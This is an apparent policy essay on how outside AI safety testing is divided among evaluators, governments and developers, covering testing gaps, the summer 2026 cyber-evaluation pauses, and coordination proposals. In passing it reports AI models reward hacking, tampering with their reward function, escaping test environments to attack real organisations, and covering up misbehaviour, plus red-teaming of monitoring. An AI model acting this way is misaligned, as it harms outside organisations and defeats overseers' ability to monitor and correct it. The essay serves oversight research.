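A model's chain of thought is useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish the chain of thought, but Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused some of its training runs to do so. Nobody could have discovered this from the transcripts alone. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits a checklist of questions to OpenAI with raising METR's confidence in the GPT-5 results, but the checklist can't reveal a mistake that the developer hasn't noticed.

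Training records also help evaluators interpret a model's behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun to add too many caveats to its answers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. An outsider testing that version for honesty without the training records might well have counted the caveats in its favour.

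Anthropic then tested how much such training matters by training a model on 80 environments (practice tasks) that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic put through the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to that degree. This is one company's experiment on a model it trained badly on purpose, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment. But if the result holds up, a list of the flawed environments used to train a model is evidence about its alignment, and only the developer has that list. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks.

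Finally, evaluators need companies' internal records because serious misbehaviour may be rare. A few hundred staged scenarios can easily miss something that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A company's logs cover far more work under real conditions. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that outside investigators of such incidents should answer and the access they might need.

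The logs may be incomplete too. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator therefore has to test the monitoring before treating a clean record as strong evidence of good behaviour. A good alignment test requires all of this access, but access isn't enough, since Anthropic already had it and still missed the problem.

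### Models at work before their release

Pre-deployment evaluations come early enough to prevent harm by the public, but by then a developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

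Suppose an outside group tests a model in the last three weeks of such a period. For the first three weeks, agents based on the model may have been writing the company's code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. If an agent hid a flaw in that code, the group's report would arrive too late to prevent it. The group would also be unlikely to find the flaw, because it sets its own test tasks and can't see what the agents did at the company.

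Some models are never released. One of the three models involved in Anthropic's summer incidents was an internal research model, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A model that exists only inside a company may never get a system card, so a reader who counts the outside tests in published cards won't know it exists.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage AI risk. The incidents of 2026 strengthened that argument, because testing itself harmed outside organisations. Anthropic had spent the spring improving its security, but later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. AISI, which had an incident of its own, concluded that harm could come from agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse released models.

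Some testing of internal use has been published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. But the report was a pilot that assessed only the period from 16 February to 16 March, so it can't account for a model that one of the four companies began using in April. METR later studied one question, AI R&D acceleration, in much more depth, but only at Anthropic.

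The evidence shows little testing of internal use at four American companies. There is no sign of comparable outside assessment at xAI or the Chinese developers. Governments may have examined some of this privately, but neither AISI nor CAISI has published a company-wide assessment like METR's.

### Which developers get tested

METR's public list of evaluations is short enough to count. In November 2026, METR listed 15 reports, going back to March 2023:

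| Models covered | Reports | Made in partnership with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | 7 | Yes |
| Anthropic only | 3 | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek, in one case with Qwen | 3 | No |

None of the reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. Lack of access can't fully explain this. METR says xAI has given it access and free tokens, and it evaluated the Chinese models without any help from their developers, most recently in a June 2025 report. It could do the same for a released Google model. METR's staff may have had more urgent work, but the list doesn't include a reason.

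METR's work covers more developers than the list shows. Its time-horizon chart includes models from other developers, and its Frontier Risk Report covers Google and Meta. xAI took no part in that report, so it has received less public scrutiny from METR than any of the other four large American developers.

Other evaluators fill part of this gap. Apollo Research has tested Meta's Muse Spark for scheming, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* names Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that AISI works with. AISI's blog has posts about particular models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, but no title or summary there names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. AISI's comparisons may include some of these models without naming them. AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October, so what is missing for Google is mostly published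 results. For xAI, little is public beyond CAISI's agreement to test its models.

A model can also be independently tested for one risk but not for others. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House's request to hold models back from AISI applied to these releases, and that a senior American official called this the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly. METR published its findings on Opus 5.5 on the day of release, but they covered only AI R&D, so British officials could not learn from them whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

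Evaluators also tend to choose the most capable or most popular models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent its first year on systems its staff expected to match or surpass the best available, which is a sensible way to spot new dangers early. Reuel and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on social harms, where American models got the most attention, followed by Chinese models, and less prominent models got far less.

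Testing only the most capable models can miss risks, because an older ability can become more dangerous when it appears in a model that anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Evaluators who tested only the most capable models would have a few months' warning, but they wouldn't know how easily users could remove an open-weight model's safeguards. AISI tests open-weight models for cyber risks, but it has published much less about how general-purpose open-weight models could help with biological weapons.

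### More tests, but are there enough?

In November 2024 Apollo Research argued that every risk domain had far fewer tests than it needed. A domain such as cyber misuse contains many threat scenarios, from fraud against individuals to attacks on power stations, and the available tests covered only a few of them. Apollo called the results spot checks. If a model failed to break into one simulated network, that was some evidence that it would fail against similar networks, but very little evidence about its abilities in the rest of the domain.

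Apollo expected the shortage to get worse. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and agents need long, realistic tasks where a quiz used to be enough. Evaluators also could not reliably measure how hard they had tried to bring out a model's abilities, so a low score did not rule out users later getting more from the model. Apollo compared this with jailbreaking, where developers search hard for ways around their safeguards before release and users then find new ones within hours or days.

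The evidence for all this was informal. Apollo said it had formed its view from conversations with developers, government institutes and other evaluators, not from structured interviews. It had no count of how many scenarios a domain contained or how many had tests, so "far fewer than needed" is hard to check.

Since then, evaluators have built many more tests. Anthropic started its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with a single set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By the time it released Mythos 5, it was also testing whether a model could find new vulnerabilities. AISI has published a method for testing models' help with fraud and the first benchmark of whether agents can break out of their containers, a common kind of sandbox. Evaluators have also improved their methods, using larger token budgets and simulated networks that take dozens of steps to attack.

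Apollo was right, though, that models would make tests harder to build. The best models now complete many of the longest tasks or cheat on them. The added testing is also uneven. Testing for cyber misuse has grown a great deal, but the published studies described so far still include only one large laboratory trial on biological misuse, and it used models from mid-2025.

Anthropic's incident review also showed that the company had examined too few of its evaluation runs, a problem that Apollo had not emphasised. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six that had led to unauthorised access. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company discovered them only in late July. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An evaluator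 that reports only how often a model succeeded could miss similar behaviour.

AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Such tools make each run easier to examine, but someone still has to decide which threat scenarios are worth testing. The shortage Apollo described has probably shrunk for cyber misuse, but there is much less reason to think it has shrunk for persuasion, crime or the effects of widespread use.

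### Testing lost in the summer of 2026

Some gaps in testing are temporary. In tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations, including those it ran itself.

The internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, but outside testing of unreleased models took longer to resume. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the outside testing had resumed, so that pause lasted at most 39 days. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* puts it at "several weeks", but Anthropic's post uses that phrase for a pause in some of its training and gives no length for the pause in outside testing. Neither of Anthropic's posts lists the tests it cancelled or delayed, so outsiders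 can't tell which models missed an evaluation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, in which agents acted against real targets during a cyber evaluation. It came to light five days after Anthropic's pause began. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reconsidered how it designs tasks.

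The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity only around 1 October. That was about nine weeks after the incident, and "most" implies that some work was still on hold. The delay is also relevant to the American request to withhold models, because AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still paused when Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models came out on 22 September. Even with early access, AISI could not have run its full set of tests on those models.

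The two pauses overlapped for much of August, when Anthropic's outside cyber testers had stopped work on its unreleased models and AISI had stopped the cyber tests most likely to reveal serious danger. AISI continued some work, and on 28 September it published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, in which the attacks were simulated and had no real targets.

The incidents also took staff time. Several AISI teams worked on the security changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Both AISI and Anthropic planned to have METR review their incidents independently. METR is a good choice, but these reviews leave its staff less time to test other developers' models.

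In what may be a lasting effect, Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet access. Before a test, evaluators should verify that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also state the limits of the exercise in the prompt and monitor the model during the test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

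These demands are reasonable after what happened, but meeting them takes time, which leaves a small group with three weeks' access less time for testing. They could also make the results less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it and can download the tools they need. A model tested without those tools may seem less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. Pausing was still the right decision, because continuing the tests might have harmed strangers.

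### What each organisation has published

The table covers work since the start of 2025. "Published" means the organisation has released methods or results, even if it withholds others. "Stated but unpublished" means the organisation or a developer has mentioned the work, but the organisation hasn't released detailed results. For instance, Anthropic has said that CAISI and AISI both tested its safeguards. "Not found" means no such work was found in METR's list of reports and updates or on AISI's blog, depending on the organisation. "Unclear" means it isn't known whether the organisation has done the work, which is often the case for CAISI because it publishes so little.

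| Domain | METR | AISI | CAISI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Not found | Published, mostly as combined results | Stated but unpublished | SecureBio: published |
| Chemical misuse | Not found | Published, as combined results | Published, as a benchmark with Scale AI | SecureBio: stated but unpublished |
| Nuclear and radiological misuse | Not found | Not found | Unclear | Unclear |
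| Cyber misuse | Not found | Published | Published | Irregular: published, with AISI |
| Safeguards against misuse | Not found | Published | Stated but unpublished | SecureBio: published in part |
| Autonomy and AI R&D | Published | Published | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alignment, including scheming | Published, mainly on whole companies | Published | Published, on cheating in tests | Apollo Research: published |
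| Persuasion and other influence | Not found | Published, as research studies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fraud and other crime | Not found | Published | Unclear | Unclear |
| Effects of widespread use | Not found | Published, as research studies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bias and discrimination | Not found | Not found | Unclear | Academics: published, mostly after release |
| Privacy | Not found | Published, in a joint exercise on data leaks | Unclear | Academics: published |
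| Environmental costs | Not found | Not found | Unclear | Academics: published, but limited by what developers disclose |
| Conditions of data workers | Not found | Not found | Unclear | Academics: almost nothing published |

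## How should the work be divided, and who could divide it?

Evaluators choose their domains separately, so several test for cyber misuse and few look at persuasion or fraud before a model is released. To divide the work better, someone would have to work out which organisation suits which test, then persuade or oblige the others to accept that division.

### Which organisation suits which test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, is the fullest attempt at the first task. It covers who should build a test, not who should run it. In practice the two questions overlap, because an evaluator who has to probe a particular model for hidden abilities needs about as much access to build the test as to run it.

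A government institute can build a test itself, build it jointly with contractors, pay outsiders to build it, or leave it to the AI company. An institute can use classified information and has no product to protect, but doing the work itself is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators grow. Outsiders can try more experimental methods, though the government has less control over quality. Companies have a lot of expertise, but also an obvious interest in a favourable result.

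The memo announces nine criteria for choosing between these arrangements, although its numbered lists contain only eight. Four concern the risk:

- the specialist knowledge that the test requires
- whether its builders need classified information
- how urgently the public needs the test
- how important it is to prevent the harm, and so how closely the builder's incentives must match the public's

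The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builders need
- what the test costs to develop
- the technical skill it requires
- how easily somebody else could verify that it works

A decision-maker first narrows the field to organisations that can build the test, then asks which of them would be fastest and which are independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker also asks whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how soon.

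Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to biological and cyber tests but not to autonomy. The table adds an autonomy test of whether agents inside an AI company could start a rogue deployment without the company noticing. The autonomy column, the urgency row and the cost of the cyber test are inferences from what evaluators have published.

| Criterion | Biology: does the model help novices? | Cyber: can outsiders get harmful help through the ordinary interface? | Autonomy: could agents start a rogue deployment unnoticed? |
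|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | High | Medium; governments and firms both have it | High, including knowledge of the company's systems |
| Classified information | Little | Some | Little, but many commercial secrets |
| Urgency | High; trials with novices are rare | Lower; several teams have tests | High; METR expected the risk to grow within months |
| Importance of prevention | High | High | High, and companies would be judging their own controls |
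| Access to the model | Ordinary use | Ordinary use | Internal models, logs and monitoring |
| Cost | Low, by the memo's estimate | Moderate | High in staff time |
| Technical skill | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease of verification | Medium | Low, for lack of standards | Low, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Best arrangement | Pay outsiders; perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify | The same | Outside evaluators who work inside the company on money from elsewhere |

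The criteria lead to a different division of work for the autonomy test, because nobody can build it without seeing the company's internal systems, but a company that built it alone would be evaluating itself. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is close to what the criteria suggest.

The low cost estimate for biology looks wrong. Thurnherr and colleagues reasoned that a study of novices involves no long technical process, but Active Site's trial took eight weeks in a laboratory and more than 20,000 paid hours from participants. Evaluators could run a cheaper study in which novices plan the work on paper, but it would miss the practical difficulties that made the trial informative. Paying outsiders may still be right, but a trial that expensive has to serve many evaluators and developers.

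The memo reaches a different answer for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. If the testers need classified information and deep access to the model, it recommends that government institutes build the test in-house. Biological testing therefore can't all go to one organisation. SecureBio could measure how much a model helps with ordinary virology, while a government team worked on the parts that only it can lawfully see.

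The memo's many authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and Britain's institute, all of which could gain from its advice that governments fund outside evaluators. The advice is sensible anyway, but the criteria leave room for judgement. For example, they don't specify how to weigh urgency against independence, and the memo says its framework is not detailed enough to make all these decisions.

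### What developers want from outsiders

Developers start from what they need from outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives these assessors three functions. For confirmation, they check the developer's tests and reasoning. For robustness, they apply methods of their own choosing or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. For supplementation, they provide knowledge or staff the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps design its internal tests.

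The Forum represents developers and would leave them in charge. It holds that outside assessments complement internal work rather than replace it, and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

A developer could use all three functions well and still have the same gaps in its testing, because none of them gives an outsider the job of asking which domains the developer has left out. Someone who confirms a biological test may notice that it ignores a certain kind of user, but will have nothing to confirm about persuasion if the developer never tested it. Assessors with their own methods have more freedom, but the Forum describes them as examining claims about a model's safety, and those are usually claims the developer has chosen to make.

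The Forum's scheme helps explain why two evaluators working in the same domain aren't necessarily wasting effort. One might re-run a developer's cyber test and find a scoring error, while the other attacks the safeguards and finds a way around them. If they use different methods and reach the same conclusion, readers can have more confidence in it.

### Why the best plan may repeat a test

An invented example shows how much coordination could gain, and when repetition is worthwhile. Two evaluators each have the staff to test two of four domains. Suppose everyone agrees on the importance of each domain: 10 for biology, 9 for cyber, 8 for loss of control and 3 for persuasion. One test of a domain finds 60% of what matters there. A second test finds 60% of the remaining 40%, which brings the total to 84%. Multiplying importance by the share found gives a score for each plan:

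| Plan | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Persuasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators test biology and cyber | 8.4 | 7.56 | 0 | 0 | 15.96 |
| One test of each domain | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| Biology twice, cyber and loss of control once | 8.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 18.6 |

Evaluators who each pick the two most important domains end up with the first plan, the worst of the three. If they talked to each other, they could raise the total by about 17%. Good planning can still leave a gap. The best plan tests biology twice and doesn't test persuasion, because a second biological test adds 2.4 points and a first persuasion test adds only 1.8.

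Now suppose persuasion has an importance of 5. A first test of it adds 3 points, so testing each domain once scores 19.2, compared with 18.6 for testing biology twice. The two plans tie if persuasion's importance is 4, and below that, testing biology twice scores higher. With these figures, a second test in one domain adds more than a first test in another only if the retested domain is more than two and a half times as important.

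The score for persuasion combines a guess about how much harm a persuasive model would do with a judgement about how bad that harm is compared with a pandemic, so no experiment can settle whether it should be a 3 or a 5. Two careful evaluators could agree on everything else and still want different plans because they score persuasion differently. Whoever sets these scores largely decides which risks go untested, so it matters a good deal who coordinates the work.

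The example also assumes that the second evaluator looks in different places from the first. If it used much the same questions and found only 20% of what the first had missed, the second biological test would add 0.8 points and the total would fall to 17.0, below the plan with one test of each domain. When persuasion scores 3, repeating the biological test is worthwhile only if the second test finds at least 45% of what the first one missed. A laboratory trial might find that much after a set of written questions, but a second set of written questions probably wouldn't.

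The example also assumes that a test finds 60% of what matters, which no one knows. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the setting of the test. For scheming, where a model may recognise the test, the figure could be much lower. Real evaluators also can't move between domains as easily as the two in the example.

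### Coordination among evaluators

The simplest arrangement would be for evaluators to tell each other their plans. They could do this through the AI Evaluator Forum, and they already act together on some questions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that those embedded in an AI company should have no other significant business with it. That conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't require anyone to reveal which models they are testing.

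To divide the tests, evaluators would have to tell each other what they are covering, and confidentiality gets in the way. An evaluator who knows an unreleased model only by a codename, and is not allowed to say who made it, can hardly ask other organisations whether they have tested it for biological risks. Developers could permit such conversations in their contracts without giving up much confidentiality, since evaluators would need to share only the name of the model and the subjects of their tests.

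Blind spots that evaluators share are harder to remove. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) complained that most of the few established evaluators had strong ties to the companies they tested, and that people with the necessary skills often know each other. They feared that such evaluators would give too little attention to risks like the concentration of economic and political power. Evaluators who think alike could divide their work efficiently and still miss a risk that an economist or a civil rights lawyer would have included.

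### Coordination among governments

Government institutes can share secrets that charities can't, and they have had an international network since November 2024. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the institutes could specialise. Those in countries with leading AI companies would build the tests that need deep access to models, and might run the most critical tests for the others. Britain and the United States did something similar on a small scale when they tested Kimi K3 together.

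A country that relied on this arrangement would have to trust results it couldn't check. If Britain had given up cyber testing because the Americans were doing it, the White House's reported request to keep new models from AISI might have left British officials without the models or the findings. Each government will probably want to keep its own tests for the risks it fears most so that it doesn't depend on an ally, even though this means countries will duplicate some work.

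A single institute could also act as a broker within its own country. In the memo's version, it would negotiate access to models for outside evaluators, see their contracts with AI companies, and judge from these whether anyone was addressing the right risks. It could keep a full, confidential list of who was testing what, which no evaluator has. This seems the most promising role for an institute like AISI, because it could use its security clearances without having to employ every kind of specialist.

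The broker would have little to bargain with, though, since neither AISI nor CAISI can demand a model. Ministers might also tell it which risks to ignore, as they told AISI to leave out bias. With budget cuts in mind, Thurnherr and colleagues warn against letting an institute become a single point of failure. An incident can also interrupt an institute's work. AISI paused after its own incident in July 2026, and outside evaluators who depended on it to arrange their access might have had to stop too.

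### A consortium that assigns tests

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted a body with real power over who tests what. They thought it would be a mistake if half of all evaluators worked on deception and none on concentration of power or long-term planning. They argued that at least one organisation should work on each important risk, with some planned repetition so that others could verify the results.

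Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium would include AI developers and evaluators, although members with a conflict of interest might have no say in decisions. It would certify evaluators for particular risks, then divide the tests of each new frontier model among them according to their strengths. Each evaluator would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model. Developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that if developers could choose, the evaluators with the lowest standards would get the most customers.

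The consortium could also set the price of each kind of test. If too many firms specialised in cyber misuse, it would pay more for persuasion tests until a firm took them on. This would address the problem in the worked example without anyone having to order evaluators to fill the gap, since they would benefit from filling it, but someone would still have to decide that persuasion tests deserved the higher price.

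Because experts are scarce, the best evaluators would concentrate on "frontier" systems, identified mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. Less experienced evaluators would handle "fringe" systems, whose abilities had already appeared in earlier models. They would test these systems just as strictly but search less for new dangers. This division looks riskier now than it did in 2023, because open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

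The main objection is that conflicts of interest would move to the consortium. If AI companies paid its fees, it would depend on the firms it was supposed to check, and if governments paid, they could threaten to cut its funding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admired the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state contributes according to its national income but has one vote. They acknowledged that even at CERN, the largest contributors have sometimes tried to get more influence.

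They acknowledged other difficulties. Fixed prices could conflict with American antitrust law, so the consortium might need an exception. They hoped to hide evaluators' identities from developers so that evaluators could reject a model without fear of losing future work, but they doubted this was realistic among people who know each other so well. Tests also take months to build, so raising the price of persuasion tests in March won't produce new ones in time for a model due in April.

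The consortium would need support from nearly every important developer and government, so its proposers were willing to start with a small trial involving a few evaluators and one AI company. In late 2026, developers and evaluators still arrange most tests between themselves, and the reported dispute over British access suggests that a worldwide body is a long way off.

### Developers and the pledges of September 2026

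For now, developers mostly decide how the work is divided, because they choose which evaluators get access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR reported that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. A company could fulfill that pledge by having one evaluator examine one subject.

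Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

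Accenture's appointment shows how a developer's choice can go wrong. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reported. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee for an evaluation, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic content. The evaluators' open letter opposed this kind of tie. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

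OpenAI took longer, and was still finalising its contracts in October when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, embedded evaluators will learn less, since much of the value of working inside a company comes from talking to its staff.

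On 16 November OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He also argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped that the pilot would lead to the access Altman had pledged.

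The pledges have therefore produced real access at two companies within three months. They have done less to spread the work across risks. METR and SecureBio cover loss of control and weapons at Anthropic, while OpenAI's first four assessors all cover subjects related to alignment and safeguards. Persuasion is not an announced subject for any assessor in either group.

OpenAI's choice is defensible because places for outside evaluators inside a company are scarce and should go first to tests that can't be done from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) puts tests for loss of control in this group, because the danger depends as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. SecureBio, by contrast, could measure GPT-5.6 Sol's biological knowledge with the access it already had. A developer might reasonably embed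 only alignment specialists, provided it also gave outside biologists enough time and a version of the model that doesn't refuse their questions.

More seriously, a developer can withdraw any of this. Apollo Research warned in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the pledges obliges a company to delay a model because an evaluator objects. Even an honest developer would rather invite tests in domains where it expects to pass.

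### What the European code requires

European rules come closest to dividing the work by risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) describes one way to comply. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to consider four risks in every case:

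- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

For each of these systemic risks, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent outsiders test it. The code applies this requirement equally to manipulation and biological weapons, so it would lead to the manipulation testing that developers and evaluators have mostly not done.

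The duty has two exceptions. A signatory needs no outside test if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. A signatory is also excused if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for example a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

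The code sets strict conditions for outside evaluations. An independent evaluator cannot depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. Evaluators should get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which stops it from learning the test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had ten for Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had about a week for GPT-5.5.

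In the worked example, the code requires one test of each domain. With persuasion at 3, that scores 18.0, which is 0.6 below the best plan but well above the 15.96 that uncoordinated evaluators would get. The simple rule also means nobody has to agree on whether persuasion should be 3 or 5. That seems a good trade-off for a regulator, particularly since developers can still pay for a second biological test.

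The main weakness is a shortage of qualified staff, and the second exception shows that the code's drafters expected it. A search for evaluators is most likely to fail for manipulation, because so few specialise in it. A developer could advertise for a month, find nobody, record the uncertainty and release the model. To prevent this, somebody would have to fund manipulation specialists before developers started looking for them.

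The exception for similar models has the same weakness as AISI's tiers of testing. To use it, a developer must find no new way for the harm to occur, no relevant difference between the models, and no material rise in scores on relevant light benchmarks. If those benchmarks miss a rise in ability, the outsiders who might have found it will never see the model.

The code's requirements are weaker for bias and privacy. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the code lists discrimination, privacy and the environment as examples to consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that discrimination doesn't qualify because older software discriminates too.

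Companies that decline to sign the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, note that the Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so a test could go ahead even if the company failed to arrange it. For example, the Office could send in a biologist whom the developer had chosen not to invite. Neither AISI nor CAISI has this power.

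The public may see little of the result. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, with sensitive material removed. These summaries must describe the risk assessment results in general terms, but the code doesn't expressly require them to list which outsiders tested for which risk. European officials could therefore know exactly where the gaps in testing are, while evaluators elsewhere would still have to guess.

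### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model from 1 January 2027. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This could make gaps in testing easier to see if developers describe the evaluators' involvement for each risk.

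Large frontier developers must hire an auditor starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers if that is later. Every year, an independent third party will audit whether the developer meets the Act's requirements for its safety framework, the document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They will judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work.

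An audit of this kind checks a company's conduct over a year, which a pre-deployment evaluation can't do. It may also cover models the company uses internally, since the framework has to address their risks. But it doesn't require anyone to test a particular model for a particular danger. An auditor could correctly find that a company had followed its framework even if no outsider had tested its latest model for biological misuse.

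The law, too, covers a narrow set of harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Bias would rarely qualify, nor would most persuasion. Lawmakers had good reason to begin with the worst outcomes, but the audits will mainly add scrutiny of risks that evaluators already focus on.

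They will also compete for the same people. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Most people who have it now work for AI companies, and so are not independent, or for small evaluators that are already overloaded. An audit firm that recruited from METR or SecureBio to meet the deadline would get qualified staff but leave fewer people to test the models.
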